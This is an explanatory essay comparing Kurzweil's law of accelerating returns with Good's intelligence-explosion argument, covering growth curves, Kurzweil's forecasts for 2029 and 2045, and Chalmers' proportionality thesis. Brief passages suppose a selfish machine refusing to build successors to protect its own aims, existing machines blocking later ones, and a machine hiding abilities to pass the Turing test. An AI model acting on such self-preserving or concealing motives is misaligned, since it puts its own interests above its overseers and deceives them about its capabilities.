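# Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and Good's intelligence explosion

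## The two authors, their texts and three kinds of growth

Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that evolutionary processes, including technology, build on their own results and so progress exponentially or faster. Kurzweil is an American inventor and forecaster. I. J. Good, a British statistician, reasoned that a machine far better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Machines would then keep producing better machines, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Writers often cite both men for a single prediction, the "technological singularity".

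Whether Kurzweil and Good argued for the same event or for two different ones affects how much support each argument has. If the event is the same, a long record of computing getting cheaper and a plausible account of machines designing machines support each other. If there are two events, either could happen without the other. Computing could in principle get cheaper for decades while people do all the design work, and a machine could begin designing its successors in a decade when chip prices had stopped falling.

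### The two men

Irving John Good (1916–2009) earned a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge and on 27 May 1941 worked his first shift in Hut 8 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers attacked German naval ciphers, according to The Guardian's *Irving John "Jack" Good*. In his curriculum vitae, hosted online by Virginia Tech (2004), Good says he was the main statistician there under Alan Turing and two later chiefs. After the war he lectured in mathematics and electronic computing at Manchester University, then worked from 1948 to 1959 at Government Communications Headquarters, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He moved to Virginia Tech in 1967. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) focuses on his contributions, which grew partly out of the Enigma work, to Bayesian inference, the use of probability to revise beliefs as evidence comes in. He spent much less of his career on machine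 intelligence. He consulted for IBM for a few weeks in 1958 and 1959, in part to evaluate the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, and a lecture from that visit contains the earliest of the texts listed below. Stanley Kubrick later consulted him for *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Kurzweil discovered computers in 1960, at twelve. Edge's *The Singularity* credits him with the first software to recognise print in any typeface, the first machine to read print aloud to blind people and the first flat-bed scanner of the modern type. He later joined Google as a researcher. His interest in trends grew out of his work as an inventor. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) recalls concluding in the 1970s that most inventions fail because of bad timing, even when engineers can get them to work. He began to model how fast processors, memory and communications improved so that he could design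 products around the parts that would be on sale when they came out. By the 1980s he was using the same models to make projections for 2000, 2010 and 2020.

This background partly explains why Kurzweil uses growth curves to predict dates. Good instead starts with a definition and works out what follows from it.

### The texts

- 1959: Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, writes up a talk he gave at IBM on 17 December 1958. The "explosion" comes on the last page of the text.
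- 1962: Good publishes "The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence" in *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection he edited. A web page at Roanoke College preserves a line from it, on machines that "could even make useful political and economic suggestions".
- 1965: Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gives the argument its best-known form and the phrase "intelligence explosion". The paper grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963. Some catalogues list it as Good (1966).
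- 1983: Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, publishes a one-page opinion piece in the January issue of *Omni* magazine. His own bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists it as his first in-print "fling at the Singularity".
- 1993: Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, expands the idea for a NASA-sponsored symposium and quotes Good at length.
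- 1999: Kurzweil publishes *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, about life after the point where human and machine thinking blur.
- 2001: Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, sets out the law in an essay that bears its name.
- 2005: Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near*, the fullest statement of his case.
- 2024: Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, brings the data up to date and keeps his date for the Singularity, around 2045.

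Good's three texts came out before Kurzweil had finished school or university, and about thirty-five years before *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Vinge came between the two men and did much to connect their ideas by applying the word "singularity", which had been used for the general acceleration of technology, to the kind of event Good described.

### What "singularity" means

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity has no finite value. The standard example, which Kurzweil also uses, is y = 1/x. When x is 0.1, y is 10, and when x is 0.001, y is 1,000. As x shrinks toward zero, y grows without limit, and at zero the division has no answer. Physicists borrowed the word for the centre of a black hole, where their equations give an infinite density.

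People who apply the word "singularity" to history usually don't mean that anything becomes infinite. The earliest such use that Vinge and Kurzweil point to is a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, which we know from a memoir by his friend Stanislaw Ulam. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be leading toward "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

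Ulam's sentence is the only record of the remark, and it is second-hand. He wrote it in his own voice, without quotation marks, and did not date the conversation. Kurzweil prints it inside quotation marks as von Neumann's words and credits von Neumann with the observation that human progress is exponential. Ulam wrote only that progress was "accelerating", which is a weaker claim. A falling stone also accelerates, but the distance it covers grows only with the square of the time. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term for a point near which a function behaves far more wildly than 1/x does near zero. Ulam and von Neumann would both have known the term, but it is unclear whether either had that meaning in mind.

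Vinge noticed early that von Neumann's remark did not quite fit his own idea. His *Omni* piece had compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into. In the 1993 paper he writes that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge himself considers superhuman intelligence essential. Without it, he writes, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In a 2001 interview, which the science-fiction dictionary entry *Singularity* excerpts, he likewise called von Neumann's notion "not quite the same thing". So Vinge, who did most to popularise the word, already saw that it covered both a time when technology changes too fast for people to follow and the appearance of minds greater than ours.

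In 2005, Kurzweil defined the Singularity by the pace of change, as a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expects machine intelligence to bring this period about, but the definition does not mention it. Elsewhere in the same book, he describes the Singularity as the culmination of a merger between people and their technology. His 2024 definition includes this merger, with people extending their brains with artificial neurons in the cloud. He consistently uses the word "Singularity" as a metaphor for our present inability to comprehend such a change, and does not expect any rate of change to become infinite. In 2005, he wrote that growth would look almost vertical to an unenhanced human but would still be finite.

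The term "singularity" is now used even more loosely. In *Welcome to the singularity*, Kahn (2026) reports Silicon Valley leaders saying that the turning point has already come. The term there means only that AI drives change faster than people can keep up. Someone can agree with that without accepting any particular growth curve or believing that an ultraintelligent machine, Good's term for one that far surpasses any human at all intellectual activities, exists yet.

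### Three kinds of growth

People call almost any fast growth exponential. Vinge's 1993 paper refers to an "exponential runaway" just after describing rounds of progress that each take less time than the one before, but exponential growth has a constant doubling time. The distinction matters because the three curves below can all look explosive on a chart, and only one of them has a singularity in the mathematical sense.

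W is the growing quantity, such as the computing power a dollar buys or the stock of technical knowledge, and t is time in years. In each row, W starts at 1 and first doubles after ten years.

| Kind of growth | Formula | Successive doubling times in years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | W = 2^(t/10) | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 … |
| Double exponential | W = 2^(2^(t/10) − 1) | 10, 5.8, 4.2, 3.2, 2.6, 2.2 … |
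| Hyperbolic | W = 20/(20 − t) | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.63, 0.31 … |

Exponential growth occurs when the yearly increase is a fixed fraction of what is already there. This can be written as dW/dt = kW, where k is constant, and the doubling time is ln 2/k, or about 0.69/k. Kurzweil illustrates it with lily pads that double every few days. When they cover a little under 1 percent of a lake, the owner feels safe and goes on holiday. Seven doublings later, the owner is surprised to find the whole lake covered. Because the doubling time never changes, an exponential curve has no true "knee", the bend that Kurzweil marks on his chart as the place where growth turns explosive. If the chart's vertical axis covers a larger range, the bend appears at a later date.

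In double exponential growth, the rate k itself grows exponentially. If k starts at k₀ and grows as k₀e^(bt), then W = W₀ · exp[(k₀/b)(e^(bt) − 1)]. The formula in the table is a case of this with convenient numbers. If W doubles once in the first decade, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth, then after forty years it has doubled fifteen times and grown by a factor of 32,768. After a century it has doubled about a thousand times. W is then extremely large but still finite, because it can double only a finite number of times by any given date.

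Hyperbolic growth needs a stronger feedback. In the simplest case, the yearly increase is proportional to the square of W: dW/dt = cW². After W doubles, it must grow by twice as much to double again, but it is growing four times as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The doubling times in the table are therefore 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. Their running total approaches 20 years but never exceeds it, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time. At year 20 the formula divides by zero, because W follows the 1/x curve from the textbook example, with x as the time remaining.

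If the yearly increase is proportional to W^a, W reaches infinity at a finite date for any power a above 1, not only for the square. A higher power brings that date closer. When a is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Of the three kinds of growth in the table, only hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date.

No physical quantity can follow such a formula to infinity. Limits on energy, materials or the time an experiment takes would slow the growth first, so the date of the infinity is better read as a deadline by which the formula must have failed. A hyperbolic curve is also hard to tell from a double exponential one when the data cover only a few doublings, because doubling times shrink in both. In the table, each hyperbolic doubling time is half the one before, whereas in the double exponential row the ratio of each doubling time to the one before rises from 0.58 to 0.71 to 0.78,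 so the shrinkage gets weaker. This difference is hard to see in noisy historical data.

Kurzweil considers hyperbolic growth but rejects it, so his Singularity is not a mathematical singularity. In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he derives equations that reach infinity at a finite date, then says that the trends so far match a double exponential and that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. Good gave no formula for the explosion when he introduced it, either in 1959 or in 1965. A machine that designs a better machine is a feedback loop, but which of the three curves it would follow, if any, depends on how much harder each further improvement is to find.

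## Kurzweil's case from long-run trends

Kurzweil argues from a pattern of accelerating progress that he finds in many technologies and, further back, in the history of life. If progress kept speeding up through a long series of inventions, and no single invention caused the acceleration, it should keep speeding up whatever the next invention is. On this view, a forecaster can estimate when human-level machine intelligence will arrive without knowing how it will work.

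### Order, chaos and feedback

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil put the law in terms of order and chaos. Some events in a process are "salient", meaning they change its nature or strongly affect its future. The time between salient events gets longer as chaos grows and shorter as order grows. The universe shows the slowing, since it went through several fundamental changes in its first second, while later changes of that size took billions of years. Life and technology show the speeding up, and Kurzweil called this half of the rule the law of accelerating returns.

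At an *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein called this part of the book more startling than its forecasts about computers, because it makes the pace of change independent of any particular material or invention. He added the condition that someone would have to be able to formalise the relationship between order and chaos.

Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, defines order as information that fits a purpose. In biology the purpose is survival, and in a program that trades shares it is profit. An endlessly alternating string of 0s and 1s is regular but carries almost no information, since anyone can predict the next digit. Doubling the length of a recording of radiation from space adds information but no order. A simpler theory that explains more has greater order and less complexity. This definition covers both DNA and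 computer chips, but it has no unit of measurement. Kurzweil's charts therefore track things that should rise or fall with order, such as the price of computing or the time between major events.

Kurzweil argues that a steady rise in order does not violate the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder in a closed system does not decrease. He says that evolution is not a closed system and draws on the disorder around it for variety. The same *Information Technology Symposium* also describes all of life and technology as insignificant compared with the entropy of their surroundings.

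Kurzweil's 2001 essay begins by explaining why progress accelerates. Each stage of evolution produces more capable methods, which the next stage uses. DNA gave living things a way to record successful designs, which made later evolution faster. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but by the early 2000s they were using computers to work out many details of the next generation. Kurzweil adds a second feedback loop, in which people invest more in improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises.

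The usual objection is that exponential growth stops when resources run out. Rabbits that reach a new continent, for example, multiply until they run short of food and space. Kurzweil accepts this for any single technical method, or "paradigm". A paradigm follows an S-curve, in which growth is slow at first, then rapid, then levels off as the method nears its limits. Kurzweil's law applies to the whole series of S-curves, in which a new paradigm takes over as the old one flattens.

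Kurzweil's clearest example is the vacuum tube. In the 1950s, engineers kept shrinking tubes to get more computing for the money, until they could no longer make them smaller and keep the vacuum. By then, transistors already had a market in portable radios. Kurzweil thinks this timing is typical, because a method that is nearing its limit gives investors a reason to pay for alternatives. This incentive makes the succession of paradigms more than luck, but it does not guarantee that physics will offer a better method each time. Kurzweil expects one because computing had already changed paradigms at least four times. He expected transistors on flat chips to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

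### The price of computing and the milestones of history

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. For each machine, he plots how many instructions per second $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. He prefers this measure to the number of transistors on a chip because it captures every kind of improvement, including better ways of organising a processor's work.

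The machines belong to five successive paradigms: the electromechanical calculators that the US Census used in 1890, the relay-based codebreaking machines of the Second World War, the vacuum-tube computer with which CBS predicted Eisenhower's election, the transistor-based computers of the first space launches, and personal computers built on integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the last of these paradigms, but the improvement began decades before the first transistor.

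On a logarithmic chart, steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but Kurzweil's plot of computing per dollar curved upward. The doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950 and two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 he put it at one year. He took this as evidence of double exponential growth.

Kurzweil also finds exponential growth in memory, communications and DNA sequencing. His favourite example of the "intuitive linear view", the assumption that today's pace will continue, comes from the human genome project. By his account, sceptical biochemists in 1990 had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome and expected the rest to take a century or more. But if the amount transcribed doubles every year, the whole job takes less than fourteen years. The project finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

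A second body of evidence covers a far longer period. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil plots major events in the history of life and technology, from the first cells to the World Wide Web. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall roughly along a straight line, so if one event is a thousand times more recent than another, the gap after it is roughly a thousand times shorter. The chart shows a gap of two billion years between the origin of life and the next event, complex cells, and a gap of fourteen years between the personal computer and the Web.

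Anyone can draw such a line by choosing suitable events. To answer this objection, Kurzweil repeats the exercise with fifteen lists compiled by others, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists disagree about dates and about what counts as an event, which makes the line thicker, but the trend remains. The physicist Theodore Modis grouped matching events from the lists into 28 "canonical milestones", which show the same progression.

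Kurzweil interprets the result as a single process that passes through six "epochs": physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the spread of intelligence through the universe. Each epoch uses the information-processing methods of the one before. The milestones matter to his case because they connect technology to biological evolution, which makes acceleration look like a general feature of evolution rather than a peculiarity of the electronics industry. He uses the computing chart, however, for his dates.

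### The model in the 2005 appendix

The appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), turns the two feedback loops into equations. It uses these quantities:

- V is the power of computation, in calculations per second per unit of cost.
- W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers.
- N is the amount of resources that people devote to computation.
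- t is time, and c₁ to c₄ are constants.

The simplest version has two assumptions. Computing power V is proportional to knowledge W, so V = c₁W. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so dW/dt = c₂V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. The solution is exponential growth, W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the initial knowledge. If c₁c₂ were 0.35 per year, for example, knowledge and computing power would both double about every two years.

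Kurzweil calls the first assumption conservative because innovations usually multiply each other's effects. If a better circuit doubles a computer's speed and a better processor design doubles it again, the computer is four times as fast. It would be only three times as fast if the two gains were added.

The second assumption is much stronger. It makes the pace of discovery depend on computing power alone, with no separate term for engineers or scientists. It also implies that a given amount of computing adds as much knowledge late in the process as early in it. If useful ideas became harder to find as knowledge accumulated, growth in this model would be slower than exponential.

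To get the upward curve in his data, Kurzweil adds the money. Resources grow exponentially, so N = c₃e^(c₄t), and knowledge now grows in proportion to resources and computing power together: dW/dt = c₂NV. Substituting for N and V gives

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) · W.

This is double exponential growth, with a growth rate that starts at c₁c₂c₃ and itself grows exponentially at rate c₄: W = W₀ · exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)].

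The 2001 essay's earlier version of this derivation contains a mistake. Kurzweil arrives at a formula of the form V = a·(b^(ct))^(dt) and calls it a double exponential, but that expression equals a·b^(cdt²), whose growth rate increases only linearly. Kurzweil corrected this in his 2005 equations.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* also gives the curve that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century machines. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

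S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

The following values come from putting years into that formula. The doubling times follow from its slope.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 8 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 8 months |

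The second level of growth is therefore fairly slow. The growth rate rises by a factor of 3.4 in a century, or about 1.2 percent a year, doubling every 57 years. In the model, that rate rises exactly as fast as N, so resources for computation should also have grown by about 1.2 percent a year. At that pace the computer industry would only have doubled in sixty years, but Kurzweil describes it growing from a handful of projects in the 1940s to revenue of more than a trillion dollars a year by 2005.

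So the equations have the right general shape, but they do not fit both the computing data and his account of spending. If spending grew as fast as he describes, they would produce a far steeper curve than the one he found. The most natural explanation is that each added dollar bought less improvement than the one before, an effect the model leaves out.

In the appendix, Kurzweil also derives a double exponential from the value of networks. He argues that the value of a network with n users is proportional to n·log(n), rather than the better-known estimate of n², because when the Internet doubles in size, its value to each user rises but does not double. Adding a term of this kind to the growth of knowledge, W, gives dW/dt = W + W·ln W, which has a double exponential solution.

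### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most quoted claim is that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. It follows from the single assumption that the overall rate of technical progress, which he calls the paradigm-shift rate, doubles every decade. This assumption is separate from the computing curve.

To reproduce the sum, suppose that progress throughout each decade runs at the rate reached by the decade's end. The first decade then runs at twice the 2000 rate and contributes 20 years of progress, the second contributes 40, and the third contributes 80. The tenth runs at 1,024 times the 2000 rate and contributes 10,240 years. The total is 20,460 years.

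That method overstates the total, because the rate only reaches its end-of-decade value on the last day. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is the integral of 2^(t/10) from 0 to 100, or about 14,800 years. Kurzweil evidently used end-of-decade rates, because he also claims that a century of progress will take only 25 calendar years. Those rates give exactly that figure, with 20 years of progress from the first decade, 40 from the second and 40 from the first half of the third. With a smoothly rising rate, a century of progress would take about 30 years.

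The difference hardly matters for an order-of-magnitude claim. Kurzweil also says the twenty-first century will see about a thousand times more progress than the twentieth, and that ratio does not depend on the method. A rate that doubles every decade grows by a factor of 1,024 in a century, so any consistent way of counting gives the same ratio. The ratio follows from the assumed doubling and is not evidence for it. Kurzweil's case therefore depends on whether the rate of progress really doubles every decade, which is hard to check because there is no agreed unit for progress in general. The nearest thing to a measurement that he offers is how long a new technology takes to reach wide use. He estimates that the printing press took about a century and the Web only a few years.

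### How Kurzweil gets to 2029 and 2045

Both dates start from an estimate of how much computing the human brain does. In 2001, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The 2005 book uses 10^16 for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does, and 10^19 for one that reproduces the behaviour of every neuron and connection.

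On the fitted curve, $1,000 buys, by around 2023, the 10^16 calculations per second estimated for the brain. If the brain needs a thousand times as much, the date moves only to about 2031, because computing per dollar is by then doubling in less than a year. This tolerance for large errors in the estimate is a strength of arguing from exponential trends.

Kurzweil calls enough computing power a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability. Software is also needed, and he expects to get much of it by reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out how each region processes information and writing programs that do the same. In 2005 he wrote that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and that researchers already had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected a detailed understanding of all the regions within two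 decades.

Kurzweil thinks this is feasible because a brain region can be simpler to describe than one of its neurons. Similarly, a few formulas describe a circuit that multiplies two numbers, though the physics of each transistor in it is complicated. As an example, he cites the engineer Lloyd Watts's software model of the human auditory system, which can locate and identify sounds much as a person does. Such functional models need about a thousand times less computing than a simulation of every detail, so he uses the lower estimate of the brain's capacity.

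Kurzweil's date for human-level AI follows from this schedule. He expected supercomputers to have enough power by 2010 and personal computers by around 2020, with effective software models of human intelligence following by the mid-2020s. Computers would then pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, conversing in text so well that judges could not tell them from people. In 1999, Kurzweil had already predicted that this would happen in 2029.

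Kurzweil does not derive that year from any equation in the appendix. He expects the hardware to be ready several years earlier, so the date depends on software, and his only evidence there is a trend in brain scanning and a set of early models. Better scans are not enough to explain what a brain is doing, so the software forecast depends much more on judgment than the hardware forecast does.

After 2029, machines would combine human pattern recognition with computers' existing advantages, such as speed, exact memory and the ability to copy a skill from one machine to another. They could also read and rewrite their own designs. Kurzweil treats this as a continuation of the trend. One objection to his forecasts is that change must slow down once it becomes too fast for people to manage. He answers that machines will by then be doing more of the work, so the acceleration can continue.

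For 2045, Kurzweil compares the computing capacity that the world produces each year with the capacity of all human brains. He puts the latter at 10^26 calculations per second, assuming 10 billion people at 10^16 each. He projects that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second and the world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. That spending would buy 10^26 calculations per second, so one year's production would match the capacity of all human brains.

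Kurzweil does not count this as the Singularity, because matching human intelligence is not yet a profound expansion of it. By the mid-2040s, he calculates, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second. The computing capacity produced in a year will then total 10^35 calculations per second, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He considers that change large enough to count as the Singularity, and sets the date at 2045.

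This calculation differs from his own fitted curve, which does not reach 10^26 until about 2049. For 2045 the curve gives about one-fortieth of that figure, which would make the year's production some 24 million times human capacity. A four-year gap is small for a forecast made forty years ahead, but the date also depends on his choice of a billion as the threshold. Nothing in the model changes at that ratio, and someone who considered a million profound enough would choose an earlier year.

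AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, notes in its summary *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* that the passage on 2045 does not mention software, although Kurzweil agrees elsewhere that substantial progress in software is necessary. The calculation treats a billion times as much computing as a billion times as much intelligence. Kurzweil can equate the two only because he has already predicted human-level software for the 2020s and assumes that it will make good use of later hardware.

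### What the 2024 book keeps and changes

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil keeps both dates and restates the law more narrowly. He writes that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. Adjusted for inflation, a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. That is between 13 and 14 doublings, which matches the doubling time of about sixteen months he gives elsewhere in the book.

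In 2005, Kurzweil had put the doubling time at about a year and expected it to shrink. He now describes the trend in the opening chart, which runs from 1939 to 2023, as a roughly straight line, which means a constant doubling time. In 2001, he had stressed that the line curved upward. Plain exponential growth can support a forecast of much cheaper computing, but the 2005 formula for the 2040s relied on growth that was faster than exponential.

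The route to software also looks different. At the start of the book, Kurzweil credits recent progress in AI to new algorithms and large amounts of data, and his leading examples are language models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. Their developers trained them on text rather than copying them from brain scans. In 2005 he based his software schedule mostly on brain scanning, so if 2029 proves right, it will be partly for a different reason from the one he gave.

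Kurzweil still uses the Turing test as the mark of human-level AI, and he has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor under rules stricter than most. He now says that a machine that could pass would have to hide some of its abilities, since instant answers to hard mathematical problems would give it away. He argues that by the time a machine passes, it will be far better than the best people in most fields.

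Kurzweil has also changed the threshold for 2045. In 2005, he predicted that new computing capacity would reach a billion times that of all human brains in that year. In the 2024 book, the threshold concerns individual people, who would connect their brains to computers in the 2030s and extend their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045.

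## Good's case from machines that design machines

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion takes up only a few sentences of his 1965 paper and uses no chart. He attributes the explosion entirely to machines that redesign themselves, which Kurzweil treats as the next stage of a trend that began with the first cells. The paper's abstract gives more space to how the brain stores meaning and memory, because Good thought that designing such a machine would require a better understanding of the brain, human thought, or both.

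### The steps of the 1965 argument

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

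Good made the last step conditional on the machine being "docile enough". *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes this condition along with the rest.

The first two steps already imply that the machine is a better designer than any person, because the definition covers every intellectual activity. But "even better machines" doesn't specify what they are better than. For an intelligence explosion, the machine has to design something better than itself, and designing better pocket calculators than people do would not be enough.

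In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills this gap. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it is among the machines people can design. It is a better designer than people, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any of those, including itself. The second machine is a better designer than the first, so the same reasoning applies to it, and then to the third.

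Good's argument assumes that a better designer can produce a better design than people ever could. But a designer can also surpass people by reaching the same design sooner or more cheaply. If people could eventually find the best possible design on their own, a superior designer would save them time but would not produce a better design.

### The lower bar of 1959

In the 1959 paper, Good writes that an explosion "will clearly occur" once a machine is "good enough" for people to put it to work designing a better one. The machine does not have to beat people at everything, so one that was brilliant at designing computers but could not follow a conversation would qualify.

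This version requires only one skill, but its threshold is circular. A machine is good enough if it can design a better one, and a sceptic doubts precisely that people can build such a machine. People could check whether a machine met the 1965 definition before any explosion began, by comparing it with themselves, but that definition requires far more ability than the explosion does.

The 1959 paper also describes how a machine might improve itself. Good says that an organisation with an aim learns if it uses experience to change its procedure in ways that tend to improve it. It makes those changes using a second procedure, which he calls "type II". Type II learning improves this second procedure, and the levels continue upward from there. He adds that an automaton could reward itself whenever it found a better way to classify its experiences, so it could sometimes improve without responding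 to anything outside itself.

To do this, it would have to recognise improvements. Good thought that a program could do so in simple cases, such as sorting points into clusters, but that in general a machine would need at least a crude measure of how simple a hypothesis is. A machine designing its successor faces the same problem on a larger scale, since it has to tell better designs from merely different ones.

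Good also guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a "critical size". People would then go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many excellent ones. He favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers because he thought this would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. His main argument does not depend on this guess, because machines that became useful gradually could still begin designing their successors.

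### The premises Good did not state

A series of ever better machines need not amount to an explosion. Suppose the first machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its human designers, the second 5 percent more than the first, the third 2.5 percent more than the second, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none ever exceeds the human designers by more than about 21 percent. To rule this out, Good needs a premise that each improvement makes the next at least as attainable.

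Good's argument also assumes that nothing outside intelligence holds the process back. Design is an intellectual activity, but somebody also has to make the parts, supply the electricity and pay for it all. Some designs need experiments that take a fixed amount of time, however clever the experimenter. Chalmers observes that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, such as energy, though he thinks foreseeable energy supplies would last for many generations of machines. A machine that improves by rewriting its own software depends less on factories than one that needs new chips at every step.

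The last unstated premise is that the machine will actually design a better one. Good's 1965 argument moves from what the machine "could" design to what "would" happen, but a selfish machine might decline to design its own replacement. It could improve itself instead. That removes the rivalry between a machine and its successor only if the machine counts the improved version as itself. If rewriting its own program might change its aims, a selfish machine would again have a reason not to proceed.

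Chalmers considers motives the most likely obstacle to an explosion. People might build machines that do not want to create successors, or the machines might conclude that successors would be against their interests. One machine that strongly valued creating greater machines would be enough to overcome this if it came first, but existing advanced machines might be able to stop a later one.

### Good's guesses about date and cost

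Good's argument is conditional. If somebody builds an ultraintelligent machine and the argument's unstated premises hold, an explosion follows, whether the year is 1980 or 2180. Stagnant chip prices might delay the machine, but the inference doesn't depend on price trends, so another fifty years of cheaper chips would not confirm it either. Because the argument gives no date, Good had to estimate one separately.

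In the 1959 paper, Good guessed that developing "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½. That is 13 to 30 years, or roughly 1972 to 1988, counting from the lecture in December 1958. The guess assumed that somebody would succeed within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He put the cost of a machine good enough to start the explosion at "say" $100,000,000 and gave no calculation.

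Good lists the considerations behind the date. He saw the number of neurons in the human cortex, which he put at about five billion, as a reason to doubt early success. But he expected electronic components to become small and cheap, and perhaps a million times as fast within ten years. He also noted that engineers could select designs intelligently, whereas evolution had worked blindly and wastefully, that computers had already had some limited success at simulating intelligence, and that people could analyse their conscious thinking by introspection. These are reasons to think the project feasible, but none of them supports an estimate of twenty years over one of fifty. To say anything about timing, Good had to project how fast components would improve, a little as Kurzweil does.

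By 1965 Good was more cautious. He judged it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* quotes a footnote dating his first draft to April 1963, so he was allowing about 37 years. In the 1965 paper, he also thought computers would probably reach a pulse rate a million times the brain's, but that an ultraintelligent machine would still need to be "ultraparallel", doing a huge number of operations at once. That requirement affects the choice of hardware more than the date it will be ready.

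Chalmers writes that Good "predicts" an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, which is firmer than Good's own wording. None was built by then, which counts against Good's judgment of the engineering but not against his inference about what such a machine would do.

### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

Chalmers states the argument most carefully. By "AI" he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and by "AI+" one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He makes all three claims on the condition that no "defeater", such as a disaster or a lack of motivation, prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create others.

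For the first step, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight. The second step requires a method of making AI that produces more intelligent systems as people improve the method. Having children does not qualify, because it creates human-level intelligence but getting better at it does not produce geniuses. Copying a brain does not qualify either, because a more faithful copy is no cleverer. Chalmers expects machine learning and artificial evolution to qualify, because people could go on improving the algorithms after the first success.

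The third step is Good's, and here Chalmers states the premise that Good left out. His "proportionality thesis" is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. In symbols, let G(x) be the intelligence of a system x, and let G′(x) be the intelligence of the best system that x can create. Whenever a is more intelligent than b, the thesis requires that

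G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

Now let AI₀ stand for people and AI₁ for the first machine they create that is more intelligent than they are. The ratio δ = G(AI₁)/G(AI₀) is then greater than 1. Since people can create AI₁, G′(AI₀) is at least G(AI₁). By the thesis, G′(AI₁) is at least δ times G′(AI₀), and therefore at least δ times G(AI₁). So AI₁ can create a machine AI₂ that is at least δ times as intelligent as itself. Repeating the step gives

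G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ · G(AI₀).

If each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, δ is 1.1, and intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. Growth is exponential in the number of generations, but the thesis does not specify how many years a generation takes. The thesis also does not have to hold forever, since 49 generations would be enough in this example if a hundredfold gain counts as superintelligence.

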